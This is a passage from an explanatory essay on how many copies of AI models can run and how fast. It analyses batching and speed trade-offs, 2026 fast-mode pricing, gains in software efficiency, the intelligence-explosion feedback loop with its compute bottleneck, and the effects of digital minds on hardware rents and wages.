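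Real hardware falls short of this. Sevilla fitted the model to 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design. The chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed, and each step took 5 milliseconds longer because of delays such as communication between chips. The table applies those three corrections to the example.

| Users sharing the rack | Ideal tokens a second, each | Corrected tokens a second, each | Corrected total | Relative cost per token |
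|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | 127 | 127 | 2,800 |
| 100 | 1,090 | 124 | 12,400 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 667 | 105 | 105,000 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 67 | 36 | 356,000 | 1 |

Cutting the batch from 10,000 users to 1,000 makes each user's stream nearly three times as fast and each token 3.4 times as expensive. Cutting it from 1,000 users to one adds only another 21% to the speed but raises the cost per token about 800-fold. Hanson expected costs for ems (brain emulations) to start rising this steeply at perhaps a million times human speed. In this example, the steep rise starts at little more than 100 tokens a second, which is 12 times Epoch AI's estimate of the speed of human thought.

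Language models differ from ems in this way because all copies of a model use the same parameters. Ems of different people have different brains, so they have nothing comparable to share, and running one of them slowly doesn't make the others cheaper to run. Copies of a language model would also lose much of the benefit of batching if each one learned from its own work by changing its parameters.

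Speculative decoding can raise this speed limit. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step, the same way it processes a prompt. The best implementations triple the writing speed when memory is the bottleneck. The technique helps less when many users share the machine, because checking the drafts takes extra arithmetic.

Long histories make batching less useful. At 128,000 tokens, each user's history is about 15 times as large as in the example, and fetching the histories of about 120 users takes as long as fetching the model's parameters. Sevilla estimated that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could write 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. At 35 tokens a second each, 500 million would be enough for 14 million copies, or about four per chip. The estimate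 treats every request as new, so more copies could run if they reused their stored histories.

### What speed costs in 2026

If Hanson's rule held for language models, a token would cost the same at any speed, because a copy running twice as fast would cost twice as much per hour and write twice as many tokens. A higher price per token for faster output therefore means that costs, or at least prices, rise more than proportionally with speed.

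Both leading developers charge more for faster output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $40 per million output tokens at standard speed and $80 in fast mode, which is up to 2.5 times as fast. An hour of a fast copy can therefore cost five times as much for 2.5 times the output. The first version of fast mode, on Claude Opus 4.6, cost up to six times the standard price for the same speed-up, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*.

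OpenAI sells a larger speedup with the Ultrafast mode of GPT-6 Astra. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports that this mode writes up to eight times as fast as the standard one. OpenAI charges six times the standard price per token for it, so running one copy at full speed for an hour would cost 48 times as much as an hour at standard speed. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, it charges three times the standard price until the end of February 2027 and six times after that.

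Customers who can wait get a limited discount. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* offers batch processing at half the standard price. For background requests on several of its models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI takes 30% off if the customer allows two hours and 40% off if the customer allows eight, so waiting four times as long saves only another 10% of the standard price.

Prices include profit and may change for reasons unrelated to hardware, but SemiAnalysis's cost estimates for the B200 also show that each token costs more at higher speeds.

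#### Chips built for speed

Another way to ease the memory bottleneck is to keep the model's parameters in very fast memory on the chip itself, as Cerebras does with chips that are each made from an entire silicon wafer. AI 2027's compute forecast puts the memory bandwidth of the WSE-3, the Cerebras chip projected for use in 2025 and 2026, at 21,000 terabytes a second, compared with 8 for a B200. But a WSE-3 has only 44 gigabytes of this memory, compared with 192 gigabytes of slower memory on a B200, and costs $2 million to $3 million to own.

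Storing Kimi K2.6 at half a byte per parameter would take 12 of these wafers, which would cost $24 million to $36 million and leave little room for users' histories. By the same forecast's figures, 72 B200s cost $3.6 million and have room for the model and thousands of users. So the wafers make sense only if customers will pay a lot for speed or if the wafers produce enough tokens to make up for their price.

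VentureBeat (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis measured Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips at 981 tokens a second, 6.7 times as fast as the next-fastest cloud service using GPUs and 23 times the median. The best GPU service therefore ran at about 146 tokens a second and the median at about 43, close to what the corrected calculation would give.

More speed is also possible without specialised chips. GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast runs on ordinary Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, the family that includes the B200, and OpenAI used its own models to improve the software that runs on them.

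### Forecasts and measured speeds

Amodei predicted in 2024 that each copy would run at 10 to 100 times human speed, which is roughly 80 to 830 tokens a second by Epoch AI's estimate of how fast people think. He added that the physical world, or the software a copy was using, might slow it down.

AI 2027's April 2025 forecast is more detailed, but it gives two estimates of what its leading company could run at the end of 2027. The summary lists a million copies running at 50 times human speed, while a table in the same document lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, or about 32 times human speed by the forecast's own measure. The summary's figures imply 2.6 times as much total output, so it's safest to treat the two estimates as a range.

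The forecast also shows how much faster its imagined company could run each copy by running fewer of them. It assumes 1,000 specialised chips, each able to fetch 720 terabytes a second, and a model with 10 trillion parameters.

- With one instance of the model on each chip and 440 copies sharing it, the company runs 440,000 copies. Each step has to fetch 16 terabytes, so each copy writes 45 tokens a second.
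- If the company spreads each instance over ten chips and lets only ten copies share it, it runs 1,000 copies. The ten chips have to fetch only 5.3 terabytes per step, and each copy writes about 1,350 tokens a second.

The fast copies are 30 times as fast, but there are 440 times fewer, so total output falls by a factor of 15. Even that may be optimistic, because the calculation leaves out delays in communication between chips. Those delays make up much of the 5 milliseconds that Sevilla found in each step. Without something like speculative decoding, a 5-millisecond delay per step would by itself keep each copy below 200 tokens a second.

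The systems of 2026 already cover most of the speeds in these forecasts:

| System | Tokens a second | Multiple of human thinking speed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, standard, spring 2026 | 30–35 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, standard, spring 2026 | 40–45 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard, spring 2026 | 50–60 | 6–7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, fast mode | 84 | 10 |
| AI 2027's table, end of 2027 | 430 | 52 |
| AI 2027's summary, end of 2027 | 667 | 80 |
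| GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips | up to 750 | up to 90 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips | 981 | 118 |

All the multiples use Epoch AI's estimate of human thinking speed. The spring figures come from Sevilla's spot checks. The fast-mode figure, from Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)*, is a median over live traffic. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol's speed in that mode, which was about 14 times its standard speed.

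Standard services are still below Amodei's range. Fast mode on a leading model is at the bottom of it, and the Cerebras services are at or above the top. On speed alone, AI 2027's forecast for the end of 2027 came true more than a year early. But OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 Sol at this speed only to a select group of customers and promised wider access as capacity grew, which implies far fewer than a million copies.

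How quickly a copy works also depends on how many tokens it needs to finish a task. GPT-5 uses 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do a person's working day of programming. If one copy writes that many in sequence at 50 tokens a second, it takes between 4 and 44 hours, so it may be anywhere from twice as fast as the person to more than five times slower. At 750 tokens a second, it takes between 18 minutes and 3 hours, which is 3 to 27 times as fast as the person. These multiples are probably closer than the ones in the table to what an employer would notice.

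### When speed beats numbers

Speed matters most for work done in sequence, or when somebody needs an answer before a deadline. OpenAI's examples for Ultrafast include diagnosing a critical system failure during the outage and judging whether a payment is suspicious while there is still time to act. A hundred slow copies could each check a different explanation for the failure, but if each check takes five hours, the engineers still wait five hours.

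For other work, even the companies that sell fast modes advise against using them. Anthropic recommends its standard mode for batch jobs and for long tasks that an agent does alone. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* gives similar advice for large data-processing jobs. This advice makes sense when nobody is waiting for the result, but a developer trying to finish a year of research before its rivals would be waiting. Speed would then be most valuable on long tasks in which each step depends on earlier ones.

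Anthropic's *Fast mode* explains that the speed-up applies mainly to writing tokens, not to the wait before the first one. For GPT-6 Astra's fast mode, Vercel reports a typical wait of 1.1 seconds and a writing speed of 84 tokens a second. At that speed, the model takes another 1.2 seconds to write a 100-token instruction to a program. Writing ten times as fast would cut the total from 2.3 seconds to 1.2, making the agent less than twice as fast. An agent that works in hundreds of short rounds goes through this wait in every round, and then waits again while the program runs.

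Experiments can cause much longer waits. OpenAI reports that its researchers often start a batch of experiments overnight and look at the results in the morning, and that with Ultrafast they are beginning to fit several rounds into a working day. Ultrafast can shorten the wait this much when the model's own searching, coding and summarising took up most of the night, but it doesn't speed up an experiment that needs eight hours of training on other chips.

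A copy that thinks at 90 times human speed would also have to wait for people, because it can't make a customer talk any faster. It could talk to other customers during the pauses, but it would need a separate history for each conversation, so it would take as much memory as running many copies.

### Ten fast copies or a hundred slow ones

Suppose a developer can assign either 10 copies at ten times human speed or 100 copies at human speed to a project. Planning takes 40 hours of human thought, and each decision depends on the one before. The work then divides into 100 separate parts, each needing 40 human hours. Finally, three experiments run one after another. Each takes 24 hours, and one copy has to think about the result for the equivalent of 10 human hours.

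| Stage | 10 copies at 10× | 100 copies at 1× |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4 hours | 40 hours |
| The 100 separate parts | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Running the experiments | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Thinking about the results | 3 hours | 30 hours |
| **Total** | **119 hours** | **182 hours** |

The fast team finishes in about two-thirds of the time. It is no faster on the separate parts, because each fast copy does ten of them in turn, and it can't speed up the experiments. It saves time only on the 70 hours of thought that can't be split among copies.

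If the copies were ems, the two teams' processors would cost about the same, but the fast team would need memory for only 10 minds. There would be little reason to choose the slow team, because fast minds can do parallel tasks one after another, but some sequential jobs can't be split among slow minds.

At 2026 prices for language models, the choice is harder. Both teams write the same number of tokens, so if fast tokens cost six times as much, as with GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast, so does the fast team. A mixed team does better than either. One fast copy can plan and think about the results while 100 slow copies do the separate parts. The project then takes the same 119 hours and costs only about 9% more than with the slow team. Hanson imagined a similar company of ems, in which one boss runs at about 21 times the workers' speed and coordinates 64 teams.

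The length of the experiments can matter more than the choice of team. If each experiment took 30 days, the fast team would need 2,207 hours and the slow team 2,270, a difference of less than 3%. If the experiments ran faster with some of the copies' chips, the developer would gain far more by reassigning those chips than by choosing the fast team.

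## Better software: more copies from the same machines

A developer choosing between copies and experiments can also get more of both from the chips it has by raising software efficiency, the amount of AI work of a given quality that a fixed amount of computing produces. Halving the computing each copy needs doubles the number of copies those chips can run. Programmers could probably install an improvement on most machines within weeks, whereas Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the time to build a gigawatt-scale data centre at about two years.

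A hardware overhang can therefore keep growing after human-level software arrives. If the available machines can run only a thousand copies of the first system, a thousandfold gain in efficiency would let them run a million.

### A modern chess program on a 1994 computer

In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue, which contained 480 chips built only for chess, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 essay by Hippke, estimates how much of that hardware a better program would have needed. Hippke simulated 10,000 matches in which Stockfish 8, a much later program, played older programs and slowed-down versions of itself. He limited how many positions Stockfish could examine in each match, then used old speed tests to work out which computers could have examined that many.

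The chess program Stockfish reached Kasparov's level at 68 million instructions a second. A 486 desktop chip from 1994 could run 70 million, so a desktop computer running Stockfish could have matched the champion three years before Deep Blue did. At its largest, the gap between modern chess programs and those of the time equaled slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power.

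The gain was smaller on very slow machines, where no program can do much, and Hippke guessed that future chess programs would not push it beyond a factor of 1,000. Neural networks, the basis of today's AI models, also performed worse on old hardware. On a 1990s Pentium, the neural-network program Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish to reach the same rating, and an old machine might not have enough memory to run a larger network. Hippke kept memory constant in the simulations, which he admitted may be unrealistic for the oldest machines.

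Chess is also unusually easy to measure, and Hippke didn't test anything else. He expected many other problems to hit limits of memory or waiting time, and said that no algorithm could drive a car on an Atari. Nobody in 1994 knew how to write Stockfish 8, and its programmers had two more decades of ideas and much faster computers to test them on. The experiment shows how much room for improvement existed, but not how quickly anybody could have made those improvements with 1994 machines.

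### How fast a fixed ability gets cheaper

Language models have improved much faster than chess programs did. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's measurements of the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, answering PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy cost about $0.30 a question. Less than eighteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did it for $0.0004 a question, a fall of about 80-fold a year, which is well above the average.

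These prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept less profit, and neither change lets an existing chip run more copies. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. Dividing the 13-fold yearly fall in prices by 1.49 leaves a nearly ninefold fall that hardware doesn't explain. Investors may have subsidized some of that, since one reader of Roodman and Bye objected that AI companies have been selling at a loss.

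In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the contribution of software to falling AI prices. They found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They then looked only at open models, which anybody can host, so competition should keep prices close to the cost of the hardware. After dividing out the falling price of chips, they found a threefold improvement per year. They attribute this to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data and designs that use only part of the model for each token.

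A higher figure, sixfold a year, comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, but it is for training. They put 179 models on one scale of ability and modelled each model's score as

**ability = k × log(training computing) + b**

Here k measures how much extra computing helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, on the assumption that models within a generation differ only in size and computing. Among the best models of their day, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, that has the same effect as multiplying computing by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year. This sixfold figure is shaky because k differed between the Llama generations, and the plausible range runs from no improvement to 50-fold a year.

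If better software cuts the computing needed for training to a sixth, the same machines can run about 2.4 times as many copies, not six times as many. Under the rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, training computing grows with the square of a model's size. A sixth of the training computing therefore corresponds to a model about 2.4 times smaller, and each copy needs about 2.4 times less computing to run. This conversion is rough, but the result is close to the threefold gain that Gundlach and colleagues found by a different method.

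*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower fall, using the posted prices of over 3,000 models. Adjusted for quality, the price per token only about halved each year. The paper covers the whole market, while the faster estimates follow the cheapest model at each level, which most buyers don't use. Zhu also found that leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the yearly rate by a factor of 1.6, although it hardly altered the ranking of models. Any rate that relies on benchmarks could be off by that much.

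| Source | What falls | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Lowest price of a given benchmark score | 13 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The part due to software | about 3 |
| Ho and colleagues | Training computing for a given ability | 6 (1 to 50) |
| Zhu | Posted token price at a given quality | 2 |

Threefold a year seems the best of these figures for counting copies on existing chips. At that rate, a set of chips that runs 1 million copies would run 27 million copies of equal ability three years later.

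### The best model may get more expensive

All of these rates are for a fixed level of ability. They don't apply to the best available model, because developers spend much of what they save on bigger models and longer reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the leading models on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of any given score fell. About half of the apparent progress on the science questions coincided with higher spending per answer. Zhu found that the price buyers paid per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

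Suppose a company's chips can run 1 million copies of last year's best model. If its software becomes three times as efficient, the same chips can run 3 million equally capable copies. Suppose also that this year's best model, even with the better software, needs ten times as much computing per copy as last year's originally did. The chips could then run 100,000 copies of the new model instead. The company would probably use the 3 million copies for routine paperwork and the 100,000 for research. A developer that always switched to its best model could have fewer copies every year even as its software became more efficient.

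The price of the first human-level system might fall especially fast. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached score falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first seller can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Losing that premium would lower the price without letting the same hardware run more copies, so the number of copies would grow more slowly than the price falls.

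### Copies that improve their own software

So far people have done most of the work of improving AI software. If AI copies could do it, their number would depend on their own work. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the number of copies as A × K ÷ c, where K is the computing set aside for running them, c is what one copy needed at the start, and A is the quality of the algorithms. Doubling A doubles the number of copies, which can then work on the next doubling. AI can't yet do all of this work. In October 2026, Epoch AI answered "Not yet" to the question of whether AI could automate AI research.

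Whether this loop speeds up depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, measures this with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. We assume for simplicity that twice as many copies do research twice as fast.

- If r is 1, the next doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last one, but there are also twice as many copies to do it. Each doubling takes the same time.
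- If r is 2, each doubling takes about 29% less time than the one before, and progress accelerates.
- If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and progress slows down even though the population is growing.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) describes simulations of this loop. They start when a developer can replace every human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The developer's hardware stays fixed from then on. Forethought drew three main inputs at random from wide ranges:

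| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of software progress at the start | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| r at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Total efficiency gain before reaching a limit | 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times | Not given |

The speed-up is much smaller than the 900-fold increase in research labour, because researchers get in each other's way and need computing power for experiments. r falls as software approaches its limit, so even a run that accelerates at first eventually slows down.

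In about 60% of the simulations, AI advanced more in less than one year than it would in three years at recent rates. In about 20%, it advanced more in that time than it would in ten years. Three years of progress corresponds to a thousandfold increase in effective computing, which means the better software has the same effect as a thousand times as much hardware.

Forethought gives the example of a developer that begins with 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top human experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. A millionfold increase in effective computing might turn them into 30 million researchers thinking 120 times as fast, each far more capable than any human expert. The numbers come from an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. A thousand times as many copies at four times the speed do 4,000 times as much thinking, so the remaining factor of 250 goes into making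 each copy more capable. Developers already face this choice between more copies and better ones.

The starting population is modest. By Epoch AI's measure of thinking speed, 30,000 copies at 30 times human speed would write about 620 billion tokens a day, roughly 3% of what OpenAI's models wrote in 2025. The end point is much less certain because it takes six years' worth of progress. In the simulations, the chance of reaching it within a year of full automation is between 20% and 60%.

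Those percentages depend heavily on guesses, as Forethought says. It assumes that software efficiency had been doubling every three months, which is a 16-fold gain each year. With the median speed-up, efficiency would double about every 11 days at first. Starting instead from the sixfold yearly rate of Ho and colleagues, which covers fewer kinds of improvement, it would double about every 18 days with the same speed-up. The distance to the limit is even harder to know. Forethought's lowest figure is a millionfold, while the whole gain in the chess test was at most a thousandfold.

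### The objection from experiments

AI researchers have to train models to find out which ideas work, and training takes chips. If the amount of hardware is fixed, a huge number of copies might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity between research labour and computing is above 1, enough labour can make up for a lack of computing. If it is below 1, the amount of computing limits how fast progress can be, however many researchers there are. At zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions, as a taxi company needs drivers and cars.

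Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), in which Davidson replies to the objection, works out the maximum speeds, assuming that labour and computing matter equally at the start:

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed of software progress, relative to today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
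| 1 or more | No maximum |

Epoch AI had based the objection on an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. At that elasticity, progress could never be more than five or six times as fast as today, even with unlimited researchers of unlimited intelligence. Forethought's simulations have no such ceiling because they use an elasticity of exactly 1.

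#### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, rather than relying on an estimate from manufacturing. Computing got much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that decade. If computing and researchers can easily replace each other, the laboratories should have used far more computing per researcher as a result.

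Whitfill and Wu first estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing at 2.58, which implies that computing would not hold back the software feedback loop. But models had also grown, and a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the latest model. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, using near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing. The price of one such experiment had risen faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity was about zero. On that estimate, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing extra.

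The data are too weak to show which version is right. They consist of 27 yearly observations, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every laboratory used a third as much computing for research as for training in every year. This assumption determines the number of near-frontier experiments, so the second estimate is especially weak. The first is also uncertain, since it dropped to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing differently.

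#### Davidson's reply

Davidson argues that figures from manufacturing are a poor guide to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by perhaps a factor of two, while the loop would change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. AI researchers can often learn from small models, whereas a washing-machine factory can't learn much by making tiny washing machines. Researchers can also stop unpromising runs early, and some improvements, such as better tools for agents, need few large experiments.

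Davidson also points out that if more efficient software halves the computing needed to train a given model, the same chips can test twice as many ideas on models of that ability. Those who think only near-frontier experiments matter would object that the frontier moves up by the same amount, so the chips can't run any more of those experiments. Davidson answers that training runs have grown faster than the world's computing for ten years, which has reduced the number of possible near-frontier experiments, but algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

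This is good evidence against the strictest version of the objection. It's weaker evidence that progress could continue on fixed hardware, because the total computing power available for experiments grew enormously over the same ten years, and researchers have never had to improve AI with a constant number of chips.

Davidson thinks an elasticity of exactly 1 is probably a little too high, and puts the likeliest value between 0.83 and 1. In that range, experiments hardly limit progress until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but may limit it severely after that. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective computing could grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. This estimate seems a better guide than the simulations because it allows for the bottleneck they leave out. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology,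 describes a workshop where experts also disagreed about how fast automated research would go.

Plentiful experiments wouldn't guarantee rapid progress either. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two factories making the same product can sell the output of both, while two research teams that make the same discovery have contributed hardly more than one team would alone. Copies of one model may be especially likely to have the same ideas. Millions of them would need good ways to divide up the work and combine the results, and the loop could slow down if those methods improved more slowly than the number of copies grew.

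### Sharing chips between researchers and experiments

Copies and their experiments compete for the same chips. According to Forethought, researchers interviewed for AI 2027 thought they would make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of their computing power. If a developer moved nine-tenths of its experiment chips to running copies, the copies would have to speed up research by two-thirds to make up for the loss.

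The benefit of better software depends on whether it reduces the compute needed for experiments as well as for running copies. Suppose a developer uses half of its chips for copies and half for experiments, and each copy needs a fixed number of experiments to be useful. If new software cuts the compute needed to run a copy by a factor of ten but leaves the compute per experiment unchanged, the developer can support only about 1.8 times as many useful copies. Even if running copies took no compute, it could support only twice as many. If the software also cuts the compute per experiment by a factor of ten, the developer can support ten times as many.

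When experiments limit the pace of research, a developer's chips could run far more researchers than it can use. Putting the surplus copies to other work would take chips away from the experiments, so the developer would still want more chips, however efficient its copies had become.

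## Why heavy use by digital minds would raise the price of hardware

A developer that wants a few more chips can usually rent them at the going rate, because its order is small compared with the world's supply. If everyone who runs digital minds wants more chips at once, the rate rises. How far it rises depends partly on how much of the world's hardware digital minds already use.

### From a small share to a large one

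Suppose digital minds use 1 out of 100 units of computing, and other users' demand stays the same. When the number of digital minds doubles, total demand rises by only 1%, from 100 units to 101. After seven doublings, digital minds account for 128 of the 227 units demanded. The eighth doubling raises total demand by 56%, to 355 units.

A short derivation turns this into a price. Let s be the share of hardware that digital minds use, and g the growth of their demand at today's price, so that g = 1 means a doubling. Total demand at today's price becomes 1 + s·g times what it was. If the price rises by a factor P, sellers supply P^e times as much, where e is the supply elasticity, and all buyers cut their use by a factor of P^d, where d is the demand elasticity. Supply then equals demand when P^e = (1 + s·g) ÷ P^d, which gives

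**price factor = (1 + s·g)^(1/(e+d))**

The table shows what happens to the price when the demand of digital minds doubles.

| Share of hardware digital minds use | e + d = 2 | e + d = 1 | e + d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| 20% | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.44 |
| 60% | 1.26 | 1.60 | 2.56 |
| 90% | 1.38 | 1.90 | 3.61 |

These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. The formula assumes that all computing sells at one price, that both elasticities are the same at every price, and that every kind of buyer cuts back equally. It also holds everything else constant, but the stock of AI computing has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the price rises only if demand grows faster than that.

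The price increase depends as much on the elasticities of supply and demand as on digital minds' share of the hardware. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) model AI and employment with an assumed supply elasticity of computing of 1, and also try 0.25 and 4. If digital minds use 60% of the hardware and the demand elasticity is 0.5, doubling their demand raises the price by 87% with a supply elasticity of 0.25, 37% with 1 and 11% with 4. In the first months after human-level software arrives, the supply elasticity would be close to zero, because nobody can build a chip factory that quickly.

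Digital minds are probably still in the upper rows of the table. The five leading developers used about 38% of the AI computing running at the end of 2025. If half of that served customers, those customers used less than a fifth of the world's total, and many of them were only chatting.

### What a machine could rent for

Nobody would pay more to run a digital mind than its work is worth. As long as a machine rents for less than that, someone can profit by renting it to run another copy. If machines are scarce, bidders could push the rent up almost to the value of the work.

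In July 2026, Dwarkesh Patel argued on his site, Dwarkesh, that if a human-level software engineer could run on one H100, the chip should rent for over $250,000 a year at current pay for engineers, 15 times the spot price. That is about $28.50 an hour, or about ten times the $2.74 that renters were paying in October.

The figure of one engineer per chip is a guess. If a worker needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and an H100 reaches 10% of its peak speed, the chip can run between 0.2 and 20 workers at once. At the same salary, it would be worth between $50,000 and $5 million a year. Even the lowest estimate is three times the spot price, and the estimates exclude the extra hours a copy can work at night and on weekends.

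Patel also expects computing prices to rise because AI developers' revenue is growing faster than their computing capacity. Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, while a leading laboratory's computing grows about threefold. If both trends continue, each unit of computing has to bring in about 3.3 times as much revenue after a year. A laboratory could achieve this by using more of its chips to serve customers, but it wants to keep them for training better models. It could also raise its profit margin. At a margin of 80%, computing takes 20 cents of every dollar of revenue. If revenue per chip rises 3.3-fold and the chips cost the same, computing takes 6 cents and the margin reaches 94%. Patel thinks a margin that high sounds crazy, so he expects much of the extra revenue to go into higher prices for computing.

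This second argument depends on the revenue trend continuing, and he says there is no deep reason that it should. The first argument doesn't rely on a trend, but it assumes a human-level AI engineer.

### Why free copying lowers pay

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion. Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who is a brain emulation. Someone offers to lend her the price of a new computer brain so that she can copy herself. She agrees if the copy could earn enough to repay the loan and still have a life worth living. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, until the pay of contract lawyers falls to the lowest amount that any one of them will accept. There are then more contract lawyers than before, but many of the original ones have lost their jobs, and a large fraction of the profession consists of copies of one person.

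Hanson listed several things that would slow this down. People have to arrange loans and build the hardware, copies have to learn new jobs, and the economy needs time to absorb them. A family of copies might also agree to limit its numbers to keep its pay up.

He later told Gizmodo that once people can make the computers quickly, the wage would fall to the cost of renting and running the hardware, a share of the cost of training, and whatever extra it takes to get two good emulations to compete for the job. The share of training can be tiny. If training an emulation for a job costs $1 million and 10,000 copies do that job, each copy has to earn back only $100.

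In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) extend the argument to all digital minds. People can keep building hardware as long as its output covers the cost of making it. Wages could then fall towards the cost of keeping a machine running, which may be too little for a human to live on.

### One equality, two time scales

Patel has the rent of a machine rising to meet the worker's pay, and Hanson has the worker's pay falling to meet the rent. Both results follow from one condition, which holds wherever people can freely copy a digital mind and rent hardware for it:

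**what one more copy earns = what its hardware costs to rent and run**

People would start more copies as long as a copy earned more than it cost to run, and owners would shut copies down if they earned less. Earnings and running costs would therefore end up equal, but this condition doesn't determine which of them changes.

In the short run, the number of machines is fixed. One more copy can't start unless another program stops, so the work stays valuable and rent rises to match its value. In the long run, manufacturers build more machines as long as the rent exceeds the cost of owning one. As more copies run, each extra copy adds less, so pay and rent fall together until the rent just covers the cost of the hardware.

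Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, derives the cost of using a machine:

**yearly rent = (interest rate − growth rate of the machine's price) × price of the machine**

Somebody who buys a machine gives up the interest on the money, and the machine loses value as newer ones get cheaper. If a machine costs $40,000, the interest rate is 5% and prices halve every two years, the rent that covers both is about $16,000 a year. In Hanson's model, wages then also halve every two years, unless interest rates rise very rapidly. He assumes that people can produce machine minds instantly, so the price of a machine is always the cost of making it.

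Without that assumption, we can use the same formula to work out a machine's price from its rent. Suppose a shortage pushes the rent of one machine to $250,000 a year. If buyers expect its price to halve every two years, they will pay up to $630,000 for it. If they expect new factories to end the shortage quickly and make the price halve every six months, they will pay only about $174,000, even though the machine's rent today is the same. Both amounts are far above the $6,400 it costs to make a B200. Most of the difference would be scarcity rent, the income that hardware earns above its cost because nobody can make more of it quickly.

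At the other extreme, SemiAnalysis estimates that owning a B200 costs the largest cloud companies $1.73 an hour. If that chip does the work of about 2.5 H100s, the hardware for Patel's engineer would cost 69 cents an hour, compared with $28.50 in the shortage. Patel expects computing to become cheap again once robots can turn sand and copper into computers. He agrees with Hanson that elastic supply would make computing cheap, but they disagree about how soon to assume it.

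Patel also mentions a bet that gives reason for caution about predicting scarcity. The biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that a basket of commodities would become more expensive between 1980 and 1990. Ehrlich lost because people found new supplies and substitutes. Patel guesses that computing is different because its supply responds much less to price.

#### Two economic habits that collide

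Byrnes's essay *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* explains why economists can give opposite answers to the same question. One well-supported principle is that a larger population finds new productive things to do, so labour keeps its value. Applied to AI that can do any job, this implies that chips will stay expensive. Another well-supported principle is that manufacturers respond to high demand by making more of a product and getting better at making it, which implies that chips will be cheap.

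If demand for socks quadrupled overnight, socks would be expensive for some weeks or months, until new factories brought the price back down. But AI workers could start new companies and invent new products, which would create more demand for AI workers, while their profits paid for more factories. Byrnes concludes that the price at any moment would depend on whether supply or demand was growing faster, but he doesn't say which he expects to outpace the other. He also concludes that the economy would likely grow by well over 100% a year.

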